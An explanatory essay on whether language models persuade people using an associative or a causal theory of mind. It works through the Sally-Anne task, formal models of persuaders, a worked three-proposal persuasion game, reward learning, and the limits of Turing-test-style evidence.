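# Associative and causal theory of mind in language models, and persuasion without a mental model of the listener

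## Two accounts of what it is to understand another mind

Theory of mind is the capacity to understand behaviour in terms of mental states such as beliefs and desires. A person uses it, for example, when they see a neighbour patting his pockets on the doorstep and conclude that he thinks he has lost his keys. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others. They called this capacity a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferred mental states can be used to predict what others will do.

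Researchers now ask the same question about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems correctly answer many of the questions psychologists use to test theory of mind, and they can change people's minds in conversation. They might do this with an associative theory of mind, having learned which cues go with which behaviour without treating mental states as causes. Or they might have a causal theory of mind, which represents beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, so that they can work out what would happen if one of them changed. The two give the same answers in familiar situations, which makes them hard to tell apart by testing. They differ most when the aim is to change what someone thinks, as in persuasion.

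### A chimpanzee and a marble

The dispute between the two explanations dates back to the study in which Premack and Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind". They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to get bananas that hung too high, lay outside the bars or sat behind a box. They froze each tape on its last five seconds and gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah picked the right one on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the same problem, in which the actor had to take heavy cement blocks out of a box before he could move it.

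Premack and Woodruff believed that Sarah saw an actor who wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They also described a rival explanation, which they called associationism. Sarah had climbed on and reached for things all her life, so she may simply have recognised the start of a familiar sequence and chosen the picture that completed it. They granted that this experiment could not decide between the two explanations. They also considered the two compatible, writing that expectations rest on associations in highly familiar situations and on theories in novel ones. Later researchers made the associative explanation more precise. Under the "behavioural abstraction hypothesis" described in *Chimpanzee minds*, a chimpanzee needs no concept of anger to respond to a threat display. After often seeing others purse their lips and bristle their hair, it groups these behaviours into a category,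 learns that a charge or a blow tends to follow, and adjusts its own behaviour.

The classic test of whether children understand other minds is the false-belief task, which psychologists have used since the 1980s. In the task, Sally puts her marble in a basket and goes out, and Ann moves it to a box while she is away. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. A child who answers "in the basket" appears to understand that Sally has a false belief, while one who answers "in the box" has reported where the marble is. The belief has to be false because if it were true, both children would give the same answer.

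*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" correctly predicts where Sally will look for her marble without attributing a belief to anyone. Leslie (2000) therefore went too far in holding that a correct prediction requires taking account of both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is.

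A small change to the story makes the two accounts predict different things. Suppose Ann telephones Sally to say that she has moved the marble. The rule still predicts that Sally will look in the basket, while anyone reasoning from Sally's beliefs expects her to look in the box. Or suppose Sally has lost interest in marbles. The rule still predicts that she will search for hers. A defender of the associative explanation can add exceptions ("unless someone has told them otherwise"), and a system with enough experience will have learned a great many of these. Its predictions will then match those of causal reasoning for every kind of case it has met before, but not for the rest. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) gives an example. Past experience of a colleague may be enough to predict how he will react if his favourite food truck is missing from its usual spot, but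 not how he will react if he finds a gorilla or his grandmother there.

### Observing and intervening

Suppose an alarm clock rings at seven every morning and the newspaper arrives a few minutes later. The alarm predicts the paper very well, but setting it for five will not bring the paper any earlier, because the ringing does not cause the delivery.

Statisticians write $P(\text{paper} \mid \text{alarm})$ for the probability of the paper given that one hears the alarm, and $P(\text{paper} \mid do(\text{alarm}))$ for its probability given that one sets the alarm off oneself. In the example, hearing the alarm makes the paper very likely, while setting it off doesn't change the chance of a paper. A predictive model, in Ho and colleagues' sense, supplies only the first kind of probability, while a causal model supplies both. Acting on the world is often the best way to learn how the two differ.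 *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* gives the example of a child testing which batteries in a drawer are good, and notes that interventions yield information unavailable to someone who only watches.

The same holds for minds, and Ho and colleagues give an example. Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north car park this morning and believes it is still there, but it has since moved to the south one. His friend Grace wants him to find it. She knows that Harold uses the south door only when the truck is to the south, so his use of that door is an excellent predictor of where he will eat. But urging him through the south door would not help, because he would still believe the truck was in the north car park and would turn north once outside. Grace has to change his belief, which she can do by getting him to look out of the south window.

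Sometimes no record of past behaviour would suggest the right way to influence someone. Suppose Grace wants Harold to find the Lebanese food truck without tipping off their officemate Luke. She announces that there are free T-shirts in the south car park, knowing that Harold would like one and Luke would not. T-shirts do not ordinarily lead people to Lebanese food, but Grace can arrive at the plan by working out what each man would do if he believed her, given what he wants. Her announcement is a white lie, and someone with worse motives could use the same skill.

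Ho and colleagues add a way of influencing people that uses no model of any kind. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, and she enjoys the smile, she may come to use the phrase more often around him without predicting anything or thinking about his mind. Repeating what has brought reward is called habit in psychology and model-free reinforcement learning in machine learning. Ho and colleagues hypothesize that people rely on habit and statistical prediction for much of daily social life, and turn to a causal model when the situation or the goal is new.

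### Where the definitions come from

The causal account owes most to Gopnik and Wellman, who argued in 1992 that the everyday understanding of minds has the structure of a scientific theory. As Moore and colleagues summarise it, beliefs and desires explain behaviour as gravity explains the movement of bodies. People can't observe them, but posit them as causes of what they can observe. The basic inference is the "practical syllogism", which *The practical other* quotes from the literature on this view: if an agent wants something and believes that a certain action will bring it about, the agent will perform that action. Changing either the desire or the belief changes the prediction, so a persuader with a causal theory of mind can predict the effect of a remark before making it.

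Moore and colleagues define associative theory of mind as a predictive mapping from mental-state cues to behaviour. Tamir and Thornton's *Modeling the Predictive Social Mind* (2018) is a major source for the idea that people use learned regularities to predict others. They proposed that people organise what they know about others in three layers, one for observable actions and two hidden ones for mental states and lasting traits. Each layer has a small number of psychological dimensions, and people use closeness along those dimensions to make predictions. *Seven computations of the social brain* describes the links within and between the layers as probabilistic paths.

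*People accurately predict the transition probabilities between actions* reports five preregistered studies that compared people's judgements of how likely one action is to follow another with estimates of the real frequencies. The judgements matched the estimates well in all five studies, so calling someone's understanding of other people associative doesn't imply that it is inaccurate.

Tamir and Thornton's framework includes mental states, so an associative model can refer to them. A system might have learned that anger tends to give way to regret, or that anxious customers tend to ask about refunds, and still have learned only regularities. Ho and colleagues likewise hold that a predictive model is essentially one that encodes correlation or sequence rather than cause, and that whether its terms are observable ("smiling") or hidden ("happy") is secondary. So the words "you seem worried"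 in a chatbot's reply don't show whether the system has a causal model of the user. The test is whether it can work out what would follow if the worry went away.

Planning theory of mind means using a causal theory of mind during an interaction to plan how to change another's mental states. Moore and colleagues took the idea from Ho and colleagues, who stress that planning is much harder than prediction. A predictor works forward from the present situation to the most likely outcome. A planner usually wants an outcome that would not otherwise happen, so she has to search many possible actions for the few that would bring it about, and keep several candidates in mind while she compares them. A person or machine could therefore have a good causal theory of mind and still plan badly with it, so a failed plan in a test is not enough to show that the causal model is missing.

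### Spectator tests

In the false-belief task, the subject hears or reads about other people and answers questions, but does not interact with those people. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to classic tests of this type. First, subjects may succeed through association alone. Second, people mostly use theory of mind in exchanges they take part in. Third, the tests measure prediction, but people also use theory of mind to bring about mental states in others.

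Work with children shows that a task can meet one of these objections without meeting the other. In the "strange stories" task, children explain why a character bluffed or spoke sarcastically. A good answer has to cite a mental state as the reason, so the task tests causal understanding, but the child is still a spectator. In "active helping" tasks, the child interacts with a real experimenter who is struggling to open one of two boxes, but Moore and colleagues judge that these tasks do not target causal understanding. Persuasion tasks, in which a child has to choose an argument that fits what a particular listener believes and likes, come closest to combining interaction with a test of causal understanding. A correct prediction in a spectator test can still be decent evidence of a causal model if the situation is new enough to the subject that no stored regularity would have supplied the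 answer.

### What a language model is, and what it might have learned

A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Developers first train it to predict text by running an enormous amount of text through the network, while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. They then train it by reward. The model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate working before it answers, which, as Moore and colleagues note, in effect gives it a much larger working memory. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 are examples, though newer models have since overtaken both.

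This procedure does not determine whether a model ends up with an associative or a causal theory of mind. A model could predict the next line of a detective story using many rules of thumb or a compact representation of who believes what, and training favours whatever lowers the error. Rewarding a model for answers that people like resembles the cases of Grace's turn of phrase and Harold's smile, which suggests that the model learns habits. But text is a richer source than a morning spent listening for the newspaper. It is full of people informing, begging and arguing with one another, often with the result written down, so it contains, in a sense, the outcomes of many interventions that the model never made. It is therefore a poor argument to say that a model's theory of mind must be associative because the model was only trained to predict.

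Whether a system represents other minds is also separate from whether it has experiences of its own. An insurer's spreadsheet can record how worried each customer is without feeling any worry. A newborn feels hunger years before it can pass a false-belief test such as the Sally-Anne task. The dispute between the associative and causal accounts is about representation, so resolving it would not settle whether a system has experiences.

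In February 2026 Moore and colleagues suggested that people have both associative and causal theory of mind, and that o3 may have only the associative kind. In their experiments, people and o3 tried to persuade a listener whose knowledge and values they sometimes had to discover. Moore and colleagues concede that the results could have other causes, such as weak multi-step planning or poor tracking of what the listener knows. Their associative label is broader than any category in Ho and colleagues. It covers predicting behaviour from cues, but also reusing strategies associated with past success, which Ho and colleagues would class as habit. A persuader that can foresee a listener's reaction may sound identical to one that merely repeats what has worked, until a listener reacts in an unusual way.

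## How a persuader could work with and without a model of its listener

### Four ways to choose a message

A door-to-door fundraiser has to decide what to say at each house. She could give everyone the speech that has brought in the most donations so far. She could talk about animal shelters wherever she sees a dog lead in the hall, because that speech has done well in houses with dog leads. Or she could try to work out what each householder believes about the charity, what he cares about, and how he would react to a fact he doesn't know yet. At many doors, all three methods would lead her to give the same speech.

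Let $m$ stand for a message, and count an attempt as a success if the listener ends up choosing what the persuader wants. A generic persuader says what works on most people and uses nothing about this listener. It sends the message

$$m^* = \arg\max_m P(\text{success} \mid m),$$

which is the one with the highest success rate across listeners in general.

An associative persuader also uses the visible cues $x$, such as the dog lead, the listener's tone of voice and everything she has said so far. It sends the message that has the best record when those cues are present:

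$$m^* = \arg\max_m P(\text{success} \mid m, x).$$

A persuader that relies on associations can tailor its messages to each listener without a causal model of any of them. Evidence of tailoring therefore shows that a chatbot is more than a generic persuader, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot has a causal model of anyone.

A causal persuader breaks the path from message to choice into steps. From the cues it infers what the listener probably believes ($b$) and wants ($d$). It then predicts the beliefs and desires she would have after hearing the message ($b'$ and $d'$), and from those it predicts her choice. Since it can't be sure what she thinks, it weighs each possibility by how likely it is:

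$$P(\text{success} \mid do(m), x) = \sum_{b,d} P(b,d \mid x) \sum_{b',d'} P(b',d' \mid b,d,do(m))\; P(\text{success} \mid b',d').$$

It sends the message for which this number is highest. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models the inference in the first step for someone watching another person move around. The model takes a procedure that plans rational action from given beliefs and desires, and runs it backwards to find the beliefs and desires that best explain the movements.

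In a fourth case, the persuader has a causal model of the listener but doesn't use it to persuade. If asked how the listener would take a certain argument, it would answer correctly, but it chooses its own messages by one of the two simpler formulas. Similarly, a doctor may know that her patient is terrified of needles and still recite the standard explanation of the procedure. Someone who heard only the recital couldn't tell that she knew, and would have to ask her about the patient separately to find out.

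Language models can behave much like the doctor. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) had language models argue for a claim to another language model, and measured how far the listener's agreement rose on a scale of 0 to 100. In some runs they gave the persuader three objections the listener might hold, with an estimate of how strongly it held each one. A small untrained model did no better with this information (8.2 points) than without it (8.4), and four larger models, including GPT-4o, gained at most 1.5 points from it. The researchers then used rewards to train the small model with the information provided. After training, it scored 19.2 with the information and 14.5 when they removed it. A list of objections is less than a causal model of the listener, but a system can evidently be given useful information about its listener and hardly use it until training rewards it for doing so.

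### Three proposals and one listener

The four persuaders are easiest to compare on a case small enough to work through by hand. Moore and colleagues explain MindGames, the persuasion game in their experiments, with an example about AI policy. The version here follows theirs, with simple numbers filled in. A listener has to choose between three proposals, which affect the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and the public's trust in them. She likes all three things equally, so each counts +1 for her. The persuader knows all the effects and wants her to choose A. The listener knows only some of them:

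| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 (unknown to her) | 0 |
| B | 0 | +1 (unknown to her) | +1 (unknown to her) |
| C | −1 (unknown to her) | 0 | +1 |

She adds up the effects she knows about, treats the others as zero, and picks the proposal with the highest total. If her current choice ties for first place, she keeps it. The persuader may leave facts out but may not make any up.

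A and B start at 0 and C at 1, so the listener prefers C. If the persuader tells her everything, A rises to 1, B rises to 2 and C falls to 0, and she chooses B. Telling her only that A increases speed brings A level with C. To get her to choose A, the persuader has to tell her that A increases speed and that C reduces safety, and say nothing about B. A is then at 1 and the other two are at 0. Of the sixteen possible selections from the four facts she is missing, including none and all four, this is the only one that puts A alone in the lead.

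Now suppose the listener dislikes safety measures, perhaps because she thinks they would give the government too much control over the technology. Safety counts −1 for her, and everything else stays as it was. She still starts out preferring C, and by the same margin. But the news that C reduces safety is now good news:

| Facts disclosed | Totals for A, B, C if she likes safety | Her choice | Totals for A, B, C if she dislikes it | Her choice |
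|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 1 | C | 0, 0, 1 | C |
| A's speed | 1, 0, 1 | C (tie) | 1, 0, 1 | C (tie) |
| A's speed and C's safety | 1, 0, 0 | A | 1, 0, 2 | C |
| All four | 1, 2, 0 | B | 1, 2, 2 | C (tie) |

The same two disclosures that persuaded the first listener raise C from 1 to 2 for the second. A generic persuader will not anticipate this. If most of the people it has dealt with liked safety, it will mention C's poor safety record to this listener too. An associative persuader will avoid the mistake only if the listener gives a cue that has accompanied this kind of failure before. If she complains about regulation, and the safety argument has failed with others who did, it will choose something else. If she has given no such cue, or has given one it has never encountered, it will treat her like the listeners she most resembles.

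A persuader that has a causal model but doesn't use it to persuade would correctly answer the question "What will she think of C when she hears that it reduces safety?", but would still make the same mistake. Only the causal persuader would work out in advance that the disclosure will backfire, once it knows or suspects that she dislikes safety. It can do this without ever having met such a listener, because it only has to change one number in its model from positive to negative.

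It would also find that no set of true facts can persuade this listener, because A can score at most 1 and C already has 1. The best message mentions A's speed and leaves out C, which works only if she is willing to choose A in a tie. People often are, and Moore and colleagues suggest that human listeners in their experiments may have gone along with the persuader's preference when they seemed to lose nothing by it. The persuader could instead try to change what she wants by arguing that safety measures are less of a threat than she thinks.

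### When a question is worth asking

A persuader that doesn't know what the listener values can ask. Asking doesn't change the listener's view of the proposals, so a persuader that considered only the immediate effect of each remark would never do it. A causal persuader can recognize that asking is worthwhile, because the answer may help it choose a better message.

Suppose the persuader in the example hasn't yet heard which proposal the listener prefers. It thinks there is an even chance that she likes all three things or dislikes all three. If she likes them, it should mention A's speed and C's effect on safety, as before. If she dislikes them, A and B start at 0 and C at −1, and it should mention that B increases speed, which lowers B to −1 and leaves A in the lead. No single message works in both cases, so without asking, the persuader has a 50 per cent chance at best. If it first asks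 what she values, and she answers truthfully, it is certain to succeed. Asking which proposal she currently prefers would work just as well, since she would name C only if she likes all three things.

In general, with $a$ standing for a possible answer, a question $q$ is worth

$$V(q) = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\, \max_m P(\text{success} \mid do(m), x, a) \;-\; \max_m P(\text{success} \mid do(m), x).$$

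This is the persuader's average chance of success if it chooses its message after hearing the answer, minus its chance if it chooses now. The difference is 0.5 in the case above, but it can be zero. Suppose the persuader knows that the listener likes speed and trust, and is unsure only whether she likes safety. It gains nothing by asking, because the usual two disclosures work if she does and nothing works if she doesn't. So a persuader that asks no questions may still have a good causal model and have noticed that the answers wouldn't help.

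Asking a question does not prove that a persuader has a causal model of its listener. Salespeople learn to open with "What brings you in today?" because customers respond well to it, and an associative persuader could pick up the same habit. Better evidence would be that the persuader stops asking about things it has already been told, and that what it says next depends on the answer. According to the 2025 paper by Moore and colleagues, a persuader that cannot see the listener's mind must realise that the listener may know and want different things from itself, identify what it needs to find out, and ask questions that will reveal it. It must then judge when it has learned enough, and choose what to disclose by considering how the listener would respond to each disclosure.

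In a conversation that Moore and colleagues reproduce from their later study, OpenAI's o3 took these steps in the wrong order. It praised a proposal in three consecutive messages for speeding up development and raising public trust, and only in the fourth did it check whether the listener, a simple program, valued those things. The listener disliked both, but o3 replied with another argument for their benefits. A generic persuader would behave much like this, although one conversation can't rule out that o3 had a better model of the listener and didn't use it.

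### Learning from reward

The fundraiser who keeps the speeches that bring in money is learning by reward, and developers train language models in a similar way. Suppose she gives each speech a score $Q(m)$, which is her estimate of how often it succeeds. After each attempt she moves the score a little towards the result $r$, which is 1 for a donation and 0 for a refusal:

$$Q(m) \leftarrow Q(m) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(m)\,].$$

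If a speech has a score of 0.5 and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1, a donation raises the score to 0.55 and a refusal lowers it to 0.45. This is simple model-free reinforcement learning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, explain that this method makes choosing quick and requires little computation, but discards information about what each action led to. If the persuader keeps a separate score, $Q(m, x)$, for each combination of speech $m$ and cues $x$, she becomes an associative persuader.

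Learning of this kind can still uncover real causes, because the learner acts rather than only watching. A system that makes sales calls and tries a discount on all sorts of customers will soon find out how much difference the discount makes. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* similarly distinguishes habits, which come from the learner's own past responses, from passive associative learning such as classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event tends to follow another.

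A persuader trained by reward can learn what its messages cause without representing any mental states. People likewise know that a switch turns on the light without knowing anything about the wiring, and that is enough until the wiring changes. In the three-proposal example, such a persuader could learn from experience that mentioning C's effect on safety makes listeners abandon C. It would have learned a true causal fact about the listeners it had met, but not that they abandoned C because they wanted safety.

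In model-based reinforcement learning, by contrast, the learner builds a model of what each action leads to and chooses by looking ahead. The classic way to tell the two kinds of learning apart is an animal experiment called outcome devaluation, which Akam and colleagues describe. A researcher trains an animal to press one lever for food pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another. Away from the levers, the researcher then makes one flavour unpleasant by pairing it with illness. When the animal gets the levers back, neither delivers food, so it can't learn anything new from pressing them. If it knows which lever leads to which flavour, it will prefer the lever for the food it still likes. If it has only learned that pressing either lever is rewarding, it will press them equally. According to *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, goal-directed behaviour adapts quickly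 when an outcome loses its value, while habits change only after new experience of reward.

Switching the listener's attitude to safety from plus to minus is a test similar to the lever experiment, but it changes what the listener wants while the persuader still wants A, whereas the lever experiment changes what the animal itself wants. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes reinforcement-learning problems in terms of states, actions, the transitions that actions cause, and the utility of each state to the learner. For a persuader, the listener's desires are part of the transitions because they determine how she will respond to a message.

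A persuader could therefore be fully model-based and still have no theory of mind. It might have learned that listeners drop C when they hear about safety and warm to A when they hear about speed, and use this to plan several messages ahead. It would fail like the others with the listener who dislikes safety, because its model predicts her choice directly from what it says. To succeed, it would need to represent what she will believe separately from how much she cares about it, then combine the two, as a causal persuader does. The standard account of model-based choice makes a similar separation for the learner's own desires. According to *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, the learner combines predictions about outcomes with separately learned information about what those outcomes are currently worth.

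Experiments by Han and colleagues give some idea of how well habits learned from one listener carry over to another. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to persuade a larger model from the same family, rewarding it for every turn that raised the listener's agreement. Averaged over three sets of topics, its score with that listener rose from 8.4 points before training to 14.7 after it. The same training lowered its score with Phi-4, a listener developed by Microsoft, from 21.5 to 16.2, but raised its score with Llama 3.1 from 5.4 to 12.9. When a different small model was trained in the same way, its score with Phi-4 rose from 19.2 to 28.6. Habits learned from one listener can therefore fail with another, though they often carry over.

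Han and colleagues also trained versions of both models with what they call theory of mind modules, which supply the predicted objections and attitudes described earlier. The attitude module is a small network that estimates from the text of the conversation how strongly the listener probably agrees with a given claim. It has learned which conversations go with which attitudes but doesn't represent why, so it fits the definition of an associative theory of mind. With Phi-4 as the listener, it brought the Qwen persuader back up to 22.0 points, about its score before any training. With Llama 3.1 as the listener, the same persuader scored 11.3 with the module, slightly below the 12.9 it scored when trained by reward alone.

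To keep training stable, Han and colleagues rewarded each turn separately, based on how much the listener's agreement had changed after her next reply. A persuader therefore gets no credit for a question that helps it two turns later. If a system trained this way rarely asked questions, that would be better evidence about the reward than about whether the system could represent someone else's mind.

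### When the persuaders choose alike and when they part

The associative and causal persuaders will usually send the same message to a listener who resembles many others they have dealt with. If a thousand people who liked safety have turned against C after hearing about its safety record, the associative persuader's success rates will favor the same message that the causal persuader would choose by reasoning about the listener.

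The difference between persuading with and without a model of the listener also shrinks when the listener is talkative. Moore and colleagues divide the persuader's job into eliciting what the listener thinks and computing which facts would then change her choice. A listener who asks "Which option should I pick to maximize environmental benefits?" has revealed her values without being asked, so the persuader only has to match facts to them. This may be one reason why o3, which usually failed when it had to question a scripted listener that volunteered nothing, did at least as well as human persuaders when Moore and colleagues used people as listeners.

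An associative persuader and a causal one behave differently when listeners combine beliefs and desires in ways the associative persuader has never met. Such combinations are easy to find. When Moore and colleagues designed their game, they found only 56 suitable sets of values and information with two attributes per proposal, but tens of thousands with three, and real people differ in far more than three respects. An associative persuader could learn the right response to each of 56 cases. With tens of thousands, it has to guess from similar cases, which is unreliable when a single change of sign can make a good argument backfire.

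The two persuaders also behave differently when the cues don't reveal what the listener values. The associative persuader uses what works on average for people who show those cues. The causal persuader can recognize that its prediction depends on something it doesn't know, and can try to find it out.

The two persuaders also differ when the goal changes. Suppose the persuader's employer now prefers B. The causal persuader can use its existing model and will tell the original listener about B's effects on speed and trust, which raises B to 2, compared with 1 for C. A persuader that has only kept scores for how often each message led to A doesn't know which messages lead to B. Ho and colleagues describe such habits as "siloed" because they guide action but can't be used to predict what anyone will do.

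*How to Change a Mind* points out another consequence of a causal theory of mind. A persuader who wants someone to do something has to make sure that they have both the relevant belief and the relevant desire, but can stop them by removing either one. If Grace wants Harold to eat at the Lebanese food truck, he must want Lebanese food and know where the truck is. If she wants to keep him away, she could tell him that the truck has poisoned someone or fill him up with pizza, two interventions that Ho and colleagues suggest. Someone who understands how beliefs and desires combine will know this about any action, while an associative persuader would have to learn it again for each one.

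A causal persuader can do worse than an associative one when its model of the listener is incomplete, and models built from beliefs and desires leave things out. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, habits, and theory of mind*, stress that people often act from habit rather than from a plan. A man who has bought the same brand of coffee for thirty years may agree with everything he is told about a rival brand and still buy his usual one. An associative persuader with good records of such customers would predict this, while a causal persuader that assumed he would act on his new belief would get it wrong. Gershman and colleagues found that people consider the balance between habit and planning when they interpret others' behaviour, so a good causal model can include habits. But including them makes the model harder to build and slower to use.

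### In-between cases

The definitions clearly separate systems that represent beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour from systems that don't, but real systems may be harder to classify. Akam and colleagues found examples of this when they simulated learners on a standard laboratory task for distinguishing model-based from model-free choice. In their simplified version, the learner chooses one of two buttons. Each button leads to its own room four times in five and to the other button's room the rest of the time. One room gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these probabilities occasionally swap.

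Suppose the learner presses the left button, ends up in the right-hand room by chance, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner will press the left button again, because pressing it was followed by a reward. A model-based learner will switch to the right button, because that button usually leads to the room where it got the reward. So researchers look for such switches as a sign of planning.

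A model-free learner can also make choices that look model-based. Akam and colleagues simulated one that had learned four fixed responses, such as pressing the right button after a reward in the right-hand room. It passed the usual test for model-based choice without looking ahead. Its choices depended only on the most recent round, so the researchers could identify it by checking whether earlier rounds had any effect.

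Another of their simulated learners is more like the persuaders. It treated the world as always being in one of two hidden states, with better rewards in either the left or the right room, and kept updating its estimate of the current state. It had a fixed response to each state. It behaved very much like the model-based learner and won about as often, although it never predicted the results of its actions. Akam and colleagues could tell the two learners apart only by fitting detailed models to the full record of choices.

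A persuader could work in the same way. It might infer from the conversation that its listener is a "safety person" or a "freedom person", and use a stock argument for that type. Because it infers a type it can't observe, it does more than link visible cues to messages. But it still doesn't have a causal theory of mind, because it couldn't work out what would happen if a safety person learned that she had been wrong about C. With more types and finer distinctions between them, its behaviour would get closer to the causal persuader's. A system might also have a causal model of only some parts of the mind. For instance, it could understand that people act on false beliefs but still assume that everyone wants what most people want.

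Another problem with the original task, which had less predictable rooms, was that planning brought no advantage. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, model-based learners won 55.7 per cent of the time and model-free learners 55.8 per cent, so nobody could have told from the winnings which learner was planning. Similarly, if persuaders were tested only on listeners whom a stock argument can win over, nobody could tell from their success rates which persuaders were using a model of the listener.

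People also move between the cases. Ho and colleagues note that many habits began as plans. If Grace has to direct Harold to the food truck every day, she will soon do it without thinking about what he believes. They add that people say "Good morning" purely out of habit, and that almost everything people say relies partly on habit or familiar phrasing. Careful planning is more likely when someone has to repair a breach of trust or give critical feedback. Ho and colleagues leave open whether a theory of mind that has become automatic still relies on the same causal representations. One could test this by having Harold stop liking Lebanese food and seeing whether Grace still directs him to the truck.

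## Whether success in conversation is evidence of reasoning about minds

### What one success is worth

When a chatbot changes someone's mind, people naturally suppose that it understood them. Whether the success supports that conclusion depends on how often a chatbot without a causal theory of mind would have managed the same thing. Let $C$ stand for the hypothesis that the persuader has a causal theory of mind and uses it, and $S$ for a success. By Bayes' rule,

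$$\frac{P(C \mid S)}{P(\text{not } C \mid S)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(S \mid C)}{P(S \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

The first fraction on the right gives the odds of $C$ before the conversation. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the success should change those odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if the conversation was impressive.

The table gives two examples with invented numbers. In both, an observer initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the persuader has and uses a causal theory of mind. One example has an ordinary listener, who resembles thousands of others and is usually persuaded by a familiar argument. The other has an unusual listener, whose combination of beliefs and desires tends to make familiar arguments fail.

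| Listener (invented numbers) | Success rate if $C$ | Success rate if not $C$ | Likelihood ratio | Probability of $C$ after a success | Probability of $C$ after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 60% | 1.03 | 20.5% | 19.2% |
| Unusual | 50% | 10% | 5 | 55.6% | 12.2% |

Holding more conversations with ordinary listeners hardly helps, because the failures count too. If 62 out of 100 succeed, the combined ratio is only 1.09 and the observer's estimate ends up at 21 per cent. The same success rate over ten thousand conversations would give a ratio in the thousands, but only if the observer knew that persuaders without a causal model succeed 60 per cent of the time. If the true figure is 62 per cent, the ratio is 1 for any number of conversations. Researchers rarely know such a rate to within two points, so a large trial with easy listeners can't replace a small one with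 difficult listeners.

The ratio also depends on the alternative to $C$. A listener whom a generic persuader fails to convince may resemble many people an associative persuader has encountered. Her change of mind could therefore be good evidence that the persuader isn't generic, but almost no evidence that it isn't associative. A persuader that has a causal model but doesn't use it succeeds and fails exactly as it would without the model, so its record of successes can't show whether it has one.

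The same correct answer can be stronger evidence of a causal theory of mind in a child than in a language model. A four-year-old who says that Sally will look in the basket has probably never heard the story before. A language model may have been trained on thousands of stories in which someone looks for an object where they left it, along with psychologists' discussions of the Sally story. It is therefore much more likely than the child to answer correctly without a causal theory of mind.

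### The Turing test

The clearest case of success in conversation is a machine that passes for a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and 36 per cent of the time without those instructions about character. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, 23 per cent of the time.

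GPT-4.5 was the same network with and without the character, so its ability to work out what other people think was the same. Adding a few lines about how to sound roughly doubled its success, which suggests that judges responded largely to its manner. Playing a shy young person to a suspicious judge may take a sense of what the judge expects, and the instructions may have given GPT-4.5 a reason to use it. But the same performance worked on most judges, which is all a generic persuader needs. Some judges also took ELIZA for a person, though it had no model of them.

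### Matching behaviour and matching computation

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that would pass any conversational test without thinking. A conversation of limited length is one of finitely many strings of characters. Programmers go through these strings and store every one in which the machine's side of the conversation makes sense. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that the machine has no more intelligence than a toaster, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it comes about.

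Nobody could build this machine, because its list would be far too long to store. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $10^{1431}$ strings of a thousand characters, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. The list would be too long even if only a minute fraction of the strings made sense. Block needed the machine only to be possible in principle, since he wanted to show that conversational success doesn't guarantee intelligence, though it can still be evidence. A language model's network is vastly smaller than Block's list, so it can't have stored all those conversations and must rely on regularities of some kind. These could be causal, or they could be a large collection of rules of thumb.

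A more realistic worry is that a model relies on a small look-up table of answers to test questions. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe a program that "learns" to multiply by storing the answer to every problem it gets wrong. Its score keeps rising, but it only looks up answers. They fear that something similar happens when companies update their models on published test questions, which they call "training away". To prevent this, they recommend testing models that researchers can download and keep fixed.

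Much of the disagreement about language models comes, in their view, from an ambiguity in the claim that a model "has" theory of mind. The claim may mean that the model attributes the same mental states as people do when it reads about the same actions. It may also mean that the model reaches its answers by the same computation as people, or, more specifically, that this shared computation has the form of a theory, in which a causal account of how minds produce actions is used in reverse to infer mental states from actions. Studies that report success mostly compare the model's answers with people's, while studies that report failure mostly alter familiar questions to find out how the model reached its answers, so both sets of findings can be correct.

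Hu and colleagues want tests of the computation behind an answer, because an answer that matches a human's can be weak evidence of how it was produced. They illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. If it touches its own forehead, researchers conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise an arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but its success would not be evidence about self-recognition in robots or in children.

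They also point out that success can have an even simpler cause. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may correctly say that Anne will look in the kitchen just because it associates forks with kitchens. One remedy is to test the same principle in a different scene. In the AGENT test, for example, a system might learn from scenes in which a figure saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit. It would then be tested on scenes in which a figure goes through a hole in a barrier instead of walking round it.

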